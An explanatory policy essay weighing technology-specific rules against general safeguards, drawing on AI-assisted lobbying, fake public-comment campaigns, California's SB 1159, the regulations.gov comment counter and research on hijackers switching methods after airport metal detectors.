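# General safeguards or technology-specific rules: the case for and against relying on strong institutions

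## The argument and its terms

In *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (March 2023), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier propose narrower bills and stricter disclosure to restrain lobbyists who use AI. They stress that none of these measures is specific to AI, and write that good governance "should and can be robust to threats from a variety of techniques and ...". On this view, measures that restrain lobbyists who work without AI should also restrain those who use it.

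That sentence put them on one side of a dispute much older than AI. When a new technology makes some harm easier to commit, a government can write a rule for that technology or put its effort into existing laws and institutions. Most writers accept that a country needs some of both. They disagree about which should get the limited money and legislative time, and about how often a new technology makes an old rule ineffective.

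### What a rule can act on

Suppose a criminal wants to steal a house by forging the owner's signature on the transfer deed. The criminal can imitate the owner's handwriting with a pen, photocopy a signature from an old letter, or generate one with an AI system.

A legislature can target the method with a technology-specific rule, which applies only when somebody uses a named technology. Under a ban on AI-generated signatures, for example, the prosecutor would have to prove which tool the accused used, but not what the accused meant to do with the result, which is harder to prove. The police could also act before anyone had lost a house. But the ban wouldn't cover pens or photocopiers, so a forger could go back to those, a switch known as substitution. It would also catch an honest owner with shaking hands who signs with the help of software.

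A forgery offence targets conduct or harm. It is technology-neutral because it covers anyone who makes a false signature in order to deceive, whatever tool they use, so legislators do not have to amend it when a new tool appears. Its weakness is that it usually applies after the forgery has happened, and then only if the police find the forger and a court can establish intent.

The legislature can also act on a chokepoint, a step that many different attacks must pass through, where one check can stop them. Every forger in this example needs the land registry to record the transfer. If the registry writes to the owner at a known address before it changes anything, the false signature fails however the forger made it, and nobody has to catch the forger first. That check is a general safeguard, an institution-level defence meant to work against many methods and actors. Other general safeguards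 include audits, disclosure duties, liability and the separation of powers. The registry's check delays honest sales, and it fails if a forger can fake what it relies on. If the registry telephones instead of writing, and the forger answers in a cloned copy of the owner's voice, the same technology defeats both the signature and the safeguard.

Some laws address a specific technology in order to let people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of the American ESIGN Act of 2000, which made electronic signatures and records legally valid. They credit it with building trust in online transactions.

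### Technology neutrality

Technology neutrality is the principle that law should regulate how people use a technology and the consequences, but leave the choice of technology to them. An emissions trading scheme is a standard example, because the government puts a price on carbon and lets each firm work out how to emit less.

The principle of technology neutrality comes from telecommunications law. The European Union wrote it into a 2002 directive on electronic communications networks, under which regulators were to treat competing networks alike and let the market decide which prevailed. The worry at the time was that officials would pick the wrong winner. Lawyers have since used neutrality to make statutes last, because a statute written in general terms should need fewer revisions than one that lists devices.

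Under general wording, somebody still has to decide what "appropriate" or "reasonable" means for a particular product. When the legislature does not, the work falls to agencies, courts and standards bodies, and firms wait longer to learn what the law requires of them. A neutral statute therefore often depends on specific, lower-level technical instructions written by people whom voters did not elect. Telecommunications was also an easy place to start, because a network has one obvious function, whereas nobody can list in advance the functions of a general-purpose technology.

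### The law of the horse

Lawyers argued over much the same question about the internet in the 1990s. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a talk at a conference on cyberspace, the US federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook (1996) took the side of general law. He borrowed the title from a former dean of the University of Chicago Law School, who was proud that the school taught no course called "The Law of the Horse". Courts decide plenty of cases about horse sales, horse races and people kicked by horses. Easterbrook thought a course that collected those cases would be shallow, and that students would learn more about kicks from the general law of torts.

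He also argued that lawyers' predictions about technology are usually wrong and that what he himself knew about networks would be out of date in five years, so trying to tailor the law to them was futile. American courts still disagreed about when a researcher could photocopy a journal article, and he thought that if they had not managed to fit the law to a machine everybody understood, they had little hope with computers. Cheaper copying might tempt more people to break the law, which could justify more prosecutors, but he wrote that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance".

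Easterbrook saw some role for legislators. He was willing to see them clarify copyright law where networks had made it unclear, and he wanted property rights in internet domain names, which people were then claiming on a first-come basis. These measures would extend ordinary property law to areas it did not yet cover.

In *The Law of the Horse*, Lawrence Lessig (1999) replied with a case in which the ordinary law stopped working. A ban on selling pornography to children works tolerably well in a shop, because the seller can see that the customer is a child. A website cannot, because requests from children and adults look the same. The rule's purpose was as sound as before, and a legislature could have used the same wording for the internet, but enforcement had depended on the seller seeing the customer. By the time Lessig wrote, Congress had legislated twice, and the courts had blocked the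 main provisions both times.

Lessig, a law professor, argued that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets, and what he called architecture, meaning the physical world or, online, the software. Law can threaten people directly or work through the other three. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, tax it, pay for advertisements against it, or require cigarettes with less nicotine. To protect children online, he suggested working through software. Browser makers would have to include a mode that signals "this user is a minor", and sites would have to refuse adult material to any browser sending the signal. This is a technology-specific rule meant to restore the condition that the old general rule had relied on.

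Lessig also saw a danger in this approach. A browser signal reveals one fact, but a digital identity certificate that solved the same problem would also reveal others, such as the user's citizenship, and would let governments restrict access on grounds unrelated to children. In the published introduction to *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig said that his claim was only about cyberspace and that he was not defending special bodies of law for every subject. He agreed with Easterbrook that a specialised course should justify itself by teaching something about law in general.

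Easterbrook and Lessig disagree less than their exchange suggests. Easterbrook's argument is strongest when a technology only makes an old wrong easier to commit, and Lessig's is strongest when the technology removes a fact that the rule assumed. Which has happened is an empirical question, and one technology can do both. AI makes fraudulent letters easier to produce, and it also makes a familiar voice on the telephone poor evidence of who is calling. The distinction can also blur. An office that reads every letter it receives is relying, perhaps without knowing it, on the effort that letters take to write, so a large enough drop in that effort removes a fact that the office's practice assumed.

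### Resilience, and the stages of harm

No rule will prevent all harm. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, define resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" and divide it into limiting the damage and recovering from it. In their example of a storm hitting an electricity network, damage is measured by the number of households that lose power, and recovery by the time the company takes to reconnect them. A resilient institution keeps its essential functions through a shock, whatever the source.

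The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens compare resilience with three other ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis estimates the danger in advance and reduces it to an acceptable level. Precaution holds the technology back until somebody shows it to be safe, and liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it. Like liability, resilience takes effect after something has gone wrong, but it requires preparation, such as stockpiles, backup systems, monitoring, product recalls, and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them. Several of these preparations are specific to one technology, as is the "kill switch" for an AI system that Marchant and Stevens give as an example, so a person can favour resilience without favouring technology-neutral rules.

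Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a finer division. They describe harm from AI as a chain in which a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, and an initial harm leads to wider consequences. Refusal training, licensing and limits on release act on the first two steps. Policies that limit who can obtain a dangerous capability are called nonproliferation. Bernardi and colleagues focus on what a society can do later in the chain, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. It can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the consequences.

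The paper's worked example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a message tailored to one employee to try to get into a company's systems. To avoid the attack, the company makes its staff's names and contact details harder to find, and the state makes the threat of punishment credible. For defence, the company trains its staff, installs tools that flag suspicious messages, and lets very few people open the most sensitive files, each only with a colleague's approval. The remedy depends on what the thief wants. If the thief is after weapon designs to sell to a foreign state, the company can keep false documents among the real ones, and the government can make it less attractive for engineers who know the unwritten parts of the work to move abroad. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion essay by one of the paper's co-authors, applies the scheme to scams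 for money, where the remedy is insurance or compensation.

The same essay cites road safety as a precedent. Deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept rising, and the reasons it gives include seat belts, crumple zones, airbags, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. This is a good precedent for adaptation, but it counts against equating adaptation with technology-neutral law, because nearly everything on that list is specific to motor vehicles.

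### The case for general safeguards

The best-known claim, about substitution, is that a rule blocking one method does little for the public if attackers can switch to another that is cheap and nearly as good. A check at a chokepoint, or a penalty for the harm itself, still applies after the switch. But where the substitutes are slow, expensive or ineffective, blocking a single method can help a great deal.

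Another part of the argument is that technology changes faster than legislatures can write statutes, a mismatch often called the pacing problem. A statute that names a technology may become obsolete or harmful before anyone repeals it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book on the global governance of AI, gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. Chesterman reports that Maas is sceptical of bans on AI techniques, because the techniques have good uses as well as bad or do not correspond to any identifiable harm. Sanders and Schneier add that rules about AI output are hard to enforce, because somebody has to recognise the output, detection tends to lag behind generation, and a lobbyist who revises a machine's draft leaves nothing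 to detect.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because experts disagree deeply about where AI is heading, and are unlikely to stop, policymakers should prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove false. A free press, protection for whistleblowers and early-warning systems would be useful in almost any future. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to bioterrorism, where controls on dangerous materials hinder attackers equally whether they learned the method from a chatbot or found it online. The argument shows that such measures are safe to adopt but not that they are enough, since a measure can be useful in every future and still fail in the worst one.

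### The case against

The oldest objection is that general safeguards are weak in practice. The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule forbids on paper and what anyone detects and punishes. People who advise enforcing the old rules properly assume that somebody will now do what nobody has done so far. Sanders and Schneier write that "we just need to more fully implement long-standing ideals", but "just" understates how much work that would take. Bernardi and colleagues note that serious measures against smoking came decades after its harm was widely understood. A new statute at least brings attention, and sometimes a budget and a named agency, but it can also go unenforced like its predecessors.

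Volume and speed make that gap wider. A rule may cover a million violations as clearly as it covers ten, but the office that enforces it may have enough staff for only ten. Sanders and Schneier concede the point about speed. They expected human lobbying to change over years and decades and AI to move much faster, and gave that as the reason the risk was pressing. Choosing between a new rule and more staff raises Easterbrook's question again.

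The law also has gaps. Chesterman points out that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel and that many countries make it an offence to leave a car unattended, so legislators must amend these laws before ships and cars can travel without people. He thinks most demands on AI need no such changes, because existing human rights and product liability law can deal with bias and unsafe products if somebody applies it. But he finds no red lines for AI that people could not control or contain, and no minimal transparency rules to ensure that an AI system's actions can be traced to a person, a company or a state.

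His worry about uncontrollable AI belongs to a further objection, that resilience is no use against harm from which nobody recovers. Marchant and Stevens accept this. They write that serious and irreversible risks make the case for precaution much stronger, and they would put experiments that make H5N1 influenza more contagious under the strictest safeguards, if anyone runs them at all. They assigned AI to resilience because they considered fears of a superintelligence destroying humanity "diffuse and distant". A reader who rejects that 2017 forecast can accept the rest of their framework and still want precaution for the most capable systems. Bernardi and colleagues, who broadly favour adaptation, raise a less dramatic version of the objection. They argue that some damage depends on how events unfold, so a shock to the labour market, left alone even for a while, could cause instability much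 harder to repair than the first job losses.

The last objection, which generalises Lessig's, is that a technology may erode the safeguard itself, as the cloned voice did at the land registry. Defenders of general safeguards can fairly answer that the registry should go back to writing letters, which is a general remedy. But the registry can act on this only if somebody there has kept up with what voice cloning can do.

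## Lobbying and mass public comments

*How AI Could Write Our Laws*, by Sanders and Schneier, is about microlegislation, the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes in ways that are hard to see. One example is a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of data from online services used by school pupils. Education advocates who cared about privacy liked the bill, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. Nobody broke a law, so there was nothing to enforce. Sanders and Schneier call such a move a hack because it follows a system's rules but defeats their purpose.

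McKay studied the health reform that became the US Affordable Care Act. She compared the written requests of 866 lobbying groups with 564 amendments that senators offered in the Senate Finance Committee in 2009, partly using plagiarism-detection software. She then matched both against records of who had given money to each senator or held a fundraiser for them. According to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, a contribution raised a group's predicted probability of getting an amendment it wanted, from 7 to 26 per cent. Groups that gave to members of the key committee had about 41 per cent of their preferences met in the chairman's draft of the bill, against 22 per cent for groups that did not.

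These are correlations from a single reform, and donors may choose senators who already agree with them. But McKay found that money mattered more where legislators showed no strong preference, which is consistent with contributions having influenced them. Sanders and Schneier write that contributions improved an amendment's chances of passing, but the Exeter figures mostly concern whether a senator would propose the amendment. Many of the innocuous-looking phrases linked to contributions never reached the bill.

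### The imagined AI lobbyist

Sanders and Schneier also read McKay's study as evidence that a computer model can predict which amendments succeed. They imagined an AI lobbyist with three parts that would draft, assess and strategise.

A developer would fine-tune a language model, meaning train it further, on past amendments and the bills they changed. The model would then draft small changes to legal text. Because such models summarise long documents well, it could also estimate whether a human reader would notice a change's real effect.

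To assess an amendment, the system would estimate how much it was worth to the client under different tax or regulatory scenarios. That estimate would serve as a score for training the drafting model. Sanders and Schneier thought assessment was the hardest of the three tasks, because the system has to turn an amendment's wording into figures that an economic model can use.

The system would plan strategy by treating legislators, agencies and lobbyists as a network. It would learn from past cases how a campaign contribution, a bad news story or an ally's public statement changes a vote, then produce a plan for getting the best amendment adopted. People would still have to meet the legislators and pay the contributions, so Sanders and Schneier expected the system to help those who were already rich and well connected. It would also let a client pursue many bills at once, including in state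 and local bodies, where a seat costs tens of thousands of dollars to win and one donor can have a lot of influence.

In March 2023 they called all this hypothetical, though parts of it existed. Lalisse (2022) had predicted roll-call votes in the US Congress with more than 90 per cent accuracy from campaign finance data and the text of bills. High accuracy is easier to reach because members usually vote with their party, but Lalisse found that donors' interests helped to predict votes in both chambers independently of other variables. Predicting a vote on a finished bill is a different task from working out which contribution would change the vote. The second task seems hard, since by McKay's own figures even a group that contributed had only about a one in four chance of getting an amendment it wanted.

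### Three remedies and the evidence for them

The three remedies in the essay would make microlegislation harder no matter who drafted it. First, Sanders and Schneier wanted bills on single subjects and more time between amendment and vote, so that outsiders could work out whom a clause would benefit. Legislatures often put unrelated matters into an omnibus bill thousands of pages long and vote on it under a deadline. A member who objects to one clause can hardly vote down the whole federal budget to remove it.

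McKay's work supports the reasoning behind narrower bills and more time to read amendments. She found that contributions were more closely linked to results at the amendment stage, which few people watch, than in floor debates and votes. *Buying Amendments?* (McKay 2019) argues that contributors are more likely to succeed when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting negative attention, and her book *Stealth Lobbying* (2022) develops the same theory. But she compared the stages of one reform, not legislatures that pass narrow bills with those that pass omnibus ones, so her results don't show how much narrower bills would achieve. Extra time also does little good if nobody uses it to read the amendments.

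The case for fuller disclosure has more evidence behind it, but the evidence is mixed. In 2008 the United States began to require lobbyists to report their personal campaign contributions, and health reform was the first major debate after that. *What do campaign contributions buy?* uses the new records to show that health lobbyists were significantly more likely to give to members of the committees drafting the law than to other members, and more likely to give during the drafting than at other times. The reporting rule evidently did not stop lobbyists from targeting their gifts in this way, but without it researchers could not have traced them.

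Disclosure also has to come before legislators decide. When Sanders and Schneier wrote, North Dakota required lobbyists to report only once a year, by which time a legislature has probably acted, and nine states did not require them to disclose how much they earned. Many states also exempted public testimony from the definition of lobbying, so people who stated a position openly did not have to report it. Sanders and Schneier propose that within a few days of a meeting, lobbyists publish a short summary of what they asked for and why they think it serves the public.

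The remaining remedy is to restrict former officials who sell access to their old colleagues. Sanders and Schneier expected AI to devalue much of a lobbying firm's work but not this part, because software cannot supply personal relationships. During the same health reform, Democracy Now! (2009) reported on a study that found at least 166 former congressional staff among the lobbyists. A later study, cited by McKay, matched lobbying disclosures to congressional employment records and found that such lobbyists are worth more mainly because of their ties to former colleagues. If that is right, banning officials from lobbying for some years after they leave office should reduce the value of those ties, because their colleagues leave too. That is an inference, however, and a short ban might only delay the selling of access.

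### Two floods of comments

Microlegislation works best when nobody notices it, but a lobbyist trying to stop a regulation often wants to appear to have many supporters. American agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules, and an organiser can fill the record with letters in the names of people who never wrote them. Faking grassroots support in this way is called astroturfing. The essay's remedies hardly address it because they target amendments, private meetings and former officials, none of which a public comment involves.

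In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The fake comments came from both sides. An industry coalition called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated 8.5 million comments for repeal, at a cost of about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old student who wanted to keep the rules used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments under fake names. James's office could not trace the source of another 1.6 million that favoured the rules.

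None of this required a language model. The coalition's campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect and sell consumers' contact details, to sign up supporters with prizes such as gift cards. The firms forged the sign-ups instead. One advertising company claimed to have persuaded more than 1.5 million people. It had copied about 1.4 million names from stolen records posted online in 2016, and most of the rest from an earlier FCC proceeding, as BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* recounts. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

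General law did catch some of those who forged the comments. Three lead generators settled with New York in 2021 for $4.4 million and promised to change their methods, and in May 2023 three more companies agreed to pay $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). The total of about $5 million is not much more than the industry had spent on the campaign. The settlements also came years after the FCC had repealed the rules. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies that funded the campaign knew of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law, although the organisers had ignored warning signs.

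The second flood of comments was much smaller. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Orange County and much of the Los Angeles area, considered two rules on gas appliances. Manufacturers, distributors and installers would have paid a fee on each new unit, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives at most a handful of comments on an item, but more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived before the meeting. The board rejected the rules 7-5.

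The emails came through CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who had paid for it. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* reports that the volume made the district suspicious, so its cybersecurity team contacted a small number of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. The district said this was too few to draw a definitive conclusion. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three might have forgotten.

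Three denials among five replies justify further investigation, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. In *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a Los Angeles Times contributor treats the whole batch as fake, which the evidence does not establish. The call for an investigation is still reasonable, because prosecutors could find out where the names came from. The district could not, and Clevinger has declined to say, citing confidentiality agreements.

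No one outside the company knows whether AI was involved, either. After the newspaper published its story, Clevinger said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, but that the company had used its AI writing tool in other campaigns and its software used AI for background tasks.

The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Insiders told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that about 250 people also joined the meeting online or in person, many of them opposed to the rules because of the cost, and that a federal prosecutor had threatened to take the board to court. Klink pointed to almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules. With a majority of two, any one of these pressures could have decided the result.

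In a similar campaign further north, the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid to oppose rules that would phase out gas water heaters. The software company Speak4 sent at least 85 letters to the regional air district, and ten people told reporters that they had not written the letters bearing their names. District staff recommended delaying the rules by a year. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, used lobbying disclosures to show that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, during the campaign. The filings do not show what the money was for, and neither Chevron nor the council would explain. Disclosure identified an interested party, as Sanders and Schneier would hope, but Green's article appeared in October, too late to help anyone reading the letters before staff made their recommendation in the spring.

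### California's SB 1159

State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 the day after the Los Angeles story appeared in February 2026. The final votes were 74-0 in the Assembly and 37-0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026). The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Sheppard's client note, *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026).

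Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), nobody may "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent that a natural person" appeared before a government agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. The section containing this ban sets no penalty. The rest of the statute excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from being "persons" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. Cabaldon's reason was that these laws impose duties on officials, such as answering a records request within ten days, and he did not think a machine was entitled to that.

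Before it was amended, the bill did not include the ban or any protection for people who use AI to write their own letters. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes their objections at length. The groups argued that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans, and that deciding accurately would require questioning people who have a right to comment under an alias. An agency could call an awkward requester an AI and ignore the request. Researchers and reporters who use AI to send the same records request to many agencies might stop doing so. The First Amendment Coalition also argued for general safeguards, saying that agencies could already turn away burdensome requests and that AI's problems "all have their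 analog equivalents and existing tools to address them".

The committee's amendments partly addressed this. People may use AI, including assistive technology for a disability, in their own dealings with an agency, provided that the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Officials must still decide what is ordinary. The committee also admitted that no agency was treating AI as a person, so it was unclear what the new definition would change.

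A ban like California's would have missed most, perhaps all, of the 18 million fake comments in 2017. The advertising company copied names out of a stolen database, and the student ran automated software. The statute defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and software that merely fills names into a form probably does not do that. The ban might also miss the air district's emails. If Clevinger's account is true, it would not apply even if somebody had forged every one of them. If his account is false, a prosecutor would have to prove both that the names were false and that AI was used, and most of the evidence would be in CiviClick's own records. CiviClick says it supports the bill and already complies.

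Deleting the words "use artificial intelligence to" from the section would make it technology-neutral, leaving a ban on knowingly and falsely representing that a natural person engaged with an agency. The ban would cover the stolen names, the student's invented ones and any letters that people in California did not authorise, whoever or whatever wrote them. A person who signed a letter drafted by a chatbot would not violate either version, because that person really did send it.

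California's older offences may not cover this conduct. One makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online without consent, according to a summary of existing law by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But the impersonator must intend to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud somebody, and a lobbyist who uses other people's names to complain about furnace fees could argue that nobody named in the letters was the target. The offence also would not cover invented people. A separate state law forbids bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election, but a letter to an air board does neither. The gap in California's law therefore applied to impersonation regardless of the technology used.

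Naming AI has some advantages. These campaigns use AI mainly to make each letter different, and organisers who lose it may have to go back to form letters, which an agency can spot and count as one campaign. The definition of a person also deals with a problem that no ban on impersonation would solve, because an AI agent can send thousands of records requests in its owner's name without deceiving anyone. Officials in the city of Vacaville told the Los Angeles Times that AI-generated requests were already slowing their answers to other residents. The ten-day deadline for replies presumably depended on requests taking a little time to write. Even so, the statute limits such requests by volume and frequency, and a legislature could apply the same limits to a person using a mail-merge program.

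Enforcement is the weak point under either wording. SB 1159 lets agencies use the verification tools that another California law requires large AI developers to provide. As the committee describes that law, the tools detect whether a developer's system made or altered audio, images or video. They could expose a fake speaker at an online meeting, but the letters at issue in Los Angeles were text. Checking for violations of a general ban is simpler, because an agency can ask the people named whether they sent the letter. The air district asked only a few people, and hardly any answered.

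An agency could instead count a comment only after the named person has confirmed it. The Bay Area district has indicated that it may replace its email inbox with a comment website, where it could add such a check. In 2021, New York's attorney general recommended safeguards against automated bulk submissions and wanted advocacy groups and their vendors held responsible for the consent they claimed to have. A confirmation step discourages people who are busy or want to stay anonymous, and it fails when the forger supplies a false email address along with the name.

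### The counter on regulations.gov

Comment counts can be wrong even when no letters are false. Regulations.gov, the website where most federal agencies collect comments, used to ask anyone who attached a file how many people or organisations the comment represented, and added whatever number they typed, from 1 to 999,999, to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a proposed Bureau of Land Management rule. The count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

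Newspapers had treated these comment totals as a measure of public feeling. Reporters wrote that a proposal on federal research grants had drawn 500,000 comments, when it had drawn just over 164,000. Marcum and Haddad also compared the numbers received and posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. Most matched closely. One exception was a maintenance order for a single model of aircraft, which showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. Such a gap can be innocent, since the Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that somebody had inflated the aircraft figure, but they could think of no other explanation.

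The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026, so the site no longer collects a figure that nobody checks. The agency did not correct the old totals. A rule about AI would not have exposed or fixed this flaw, and neither would a rule against impersonation, because people could enter any number without pretending to be someone else.

A more basic safeguard is to give no weight to the number of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that federal administrative law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of each distinct argument matters, and a million copies of one letter count as one argument. This makes forged mass comments much less useful, at least in law. The safeguard is less effective for an elected or politically appointed board, whose members have reason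 to care how many people seem angry.

AI also weakens this safeguard because a language model can produce many different arguments, whereas the forgers of 2017 could only multiply signatures. The California committee's analysis describes Objector, a British service that reads a planning application, looks for grounds to refuse it and writes the letter of objection. Its users are real people and their objections may be sound, so neither version of the impersonation ban applies, but officials still have to read every letter. Better ways of sorting comments and more staff would help, and both are general remedies. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, asked for views on how agencies process comments.

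Sanders and Schneier granted that AI is special in one respect, its speed, and the response times in these cases show why that matters. New York reached its first settlements over the FCC comments about four years after they were filed, and later ones after six. California's AI-specific statute takes effect about 19 months after the air board's vote. The General Services Administration dropped its faulty question within about two months of Marcum and Haddad's first post about it, though they don't know whether the post was the reason. The essay's remedies seem likely to take longer than any of these, because each needs legislators to change rules that many of them benefit from.

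## Airport metal detectors and attackers who switch methods

California bans using AI to impersonate commenters, but an organiser can still copy names from a stolen database, as forgers did in 2017. Whether the ban is useless depends on how well the remaining methods work. Economists and criminologists have studied the same question for decades, most closely in aircraft hijacking, where airports blocked one kind of attack and researchers could count how often the others occurred.

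### A model of switching

Suppose a terrorist group can hijack an aircraft, which would do 10 units of damage, or seize hostages in a building, which would do 8. It has the means for one attack and picks the more damaging. If the government makes hijacking impossible, the group seizes the building, and the damage falls only from 10 units to 8. If the government instead adopts a general safeguard, such as infiltrating the group, that cuts the damage from either method by 30 per cent, a hijacking would do 7 units of damage and a hostage-taking 5.6, so the group would still hijack an aircraft.

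The ban does much better when the attackers' substitute does little damage. If seizing the building would do only 1 unit of damage, blocking hijackings cuts the loss to 1, while the loss with the safeguard is still 7.

| Government's choice | Loss if hostage-taking does 8 | Loss if hostage-taking does 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Block hijacking | 8 | 1 |
| Weaken both methods by 30 per cent | 7 | 7 |
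| Do both | 5.6 | 0.7 |

In general, let D₁ be the damage from the attacker's best method, D₂ the damage from the next best, and r the fraction by which the safeguard weakens every method. Banning the best method leaves a loss of D₂, and the safeguard leaves a loss of (1 − r) × D₁, so the ban is better when D₂ is smaller than (1 − r) × D₁. In the example, the ban is better if hostage-taking would do less than 7 units of damage. The same comparison applies to fraudsters who move from one payment channel to another.

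Under the model's assumption that attackers rank methods by the damage they do to the public, a ban may achieve little, but it can't make matters worse. Real attackers may care more about publicity or ransom. If a group slightly preferred a method that did 3 units of damage over one that did 9, banning the first would triple the damage. Another assumption is that the group always attacks. If any attack required the equivalent of 2 units in money, people and risk, a ban that left only a method worth 1 unit to the group would stop it from attacking.

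The economists Enders and Sandler set out a fuller version in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (2001). A terrorist group divides limited resources between attacks and legal activities, such as propaganda. It divides its attack spending among methods so that the last dollar spent on each brings the same expected gain. When a government makes one method harder, the group spends more on the others. Enders and Sandler conclude that governments must make all methods harder, for example by reducing the group's resources.

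### Hijackings after 1973

In September 1970, President Nixon announced a programme against hijacking. According to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, a federal rule of February 1972 required airlines to screen every passenger by one or more listed methods, including a behavioural profile and a metal detector. US airports began installing metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and major airports in other countries followed within about a year.

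Enders and Sandler (1993) measured the effect in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks (those involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression, uses one equation for each kind of attack. Each equation predicts the number of, say, kidnappings in a quarter from the numbers of kidnappings, hijackings and other attacks in earlier quarters. They also added a variable for each of six policies, which is zero before the policy starts and one afterwards. Its coefficient estimates how much the policy changed the count, after allowing for the way different kinds of attack normally rise and fall together.

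*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports estimates from 1993 that metal detectors led to 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds and 7 more assassinations. Together, these changes amount to about five more attacks per quarter. That is not the net change in all terrorism, because threats and incidents involving diplomats fell. An earlier analysis of hijackings alone found a drop of almost 11 per quarter from an average of just over 16.

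The number of attacks is also a poor guide to the number of deaths. In the 2001 paper, Enders and Sandler used data up to the middle of 1996 on incidents in which at least one person died. They estimated that metal detectors immediately added 5.62 of these incidents per quarter. About 41 per cent of one quarter's level carried over to the next, so a lasting effect of that size would grow to 5.62 ÷ (1 − 0.406), or about 9.5 extra fatal incidents per quarter.

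When Enders and Sandler added data up to the end of 1999, the immediate effect fell to 4.71 and was no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They warned that a change the model attributes to a policy may be due to other events at about the same time. Palestinian groups and left-wing groups in Europe were also running campaigns in the mid-1970s, and these might have killed more people whatever airports did. Enders and Sandler thought this problem did not affect their finding on hijackings because the fall was so large and lasted so long. The rise in other attacks is less certain, and the data cannot show whether would-be hijackers carried them out.

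Some attackers kept hijacking planes but changed their weapons. Sandler notes that they replaced metal guns with plastic ones and grenades with bottles of flammable liquid to get past metal detectors. The detectors work only against hijackers who carry metal, a much narrower group than all hijackers, let alone all terrorists.

### Embassies, laws and raids

After the United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. In the long run, Enders and Sandler found fewer barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, but more assassinations. Terrorists killed diplomats and military staff after they left the protected compounds. Embassy attacks had usually injured nobody, so blocking one method may have moved attackers to a more harmful one. According to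 Enders, Sandler and Cauley's *Assessing the impact of terrorist‐thwarting policies* (1990), tighter security at American missions also put other countries' diplomats at somewhat greater risk. The 2001 paper links a further round of fortification in 1985 to a better result, about five or six fewer fatal incidents per quarter, counting all methods.

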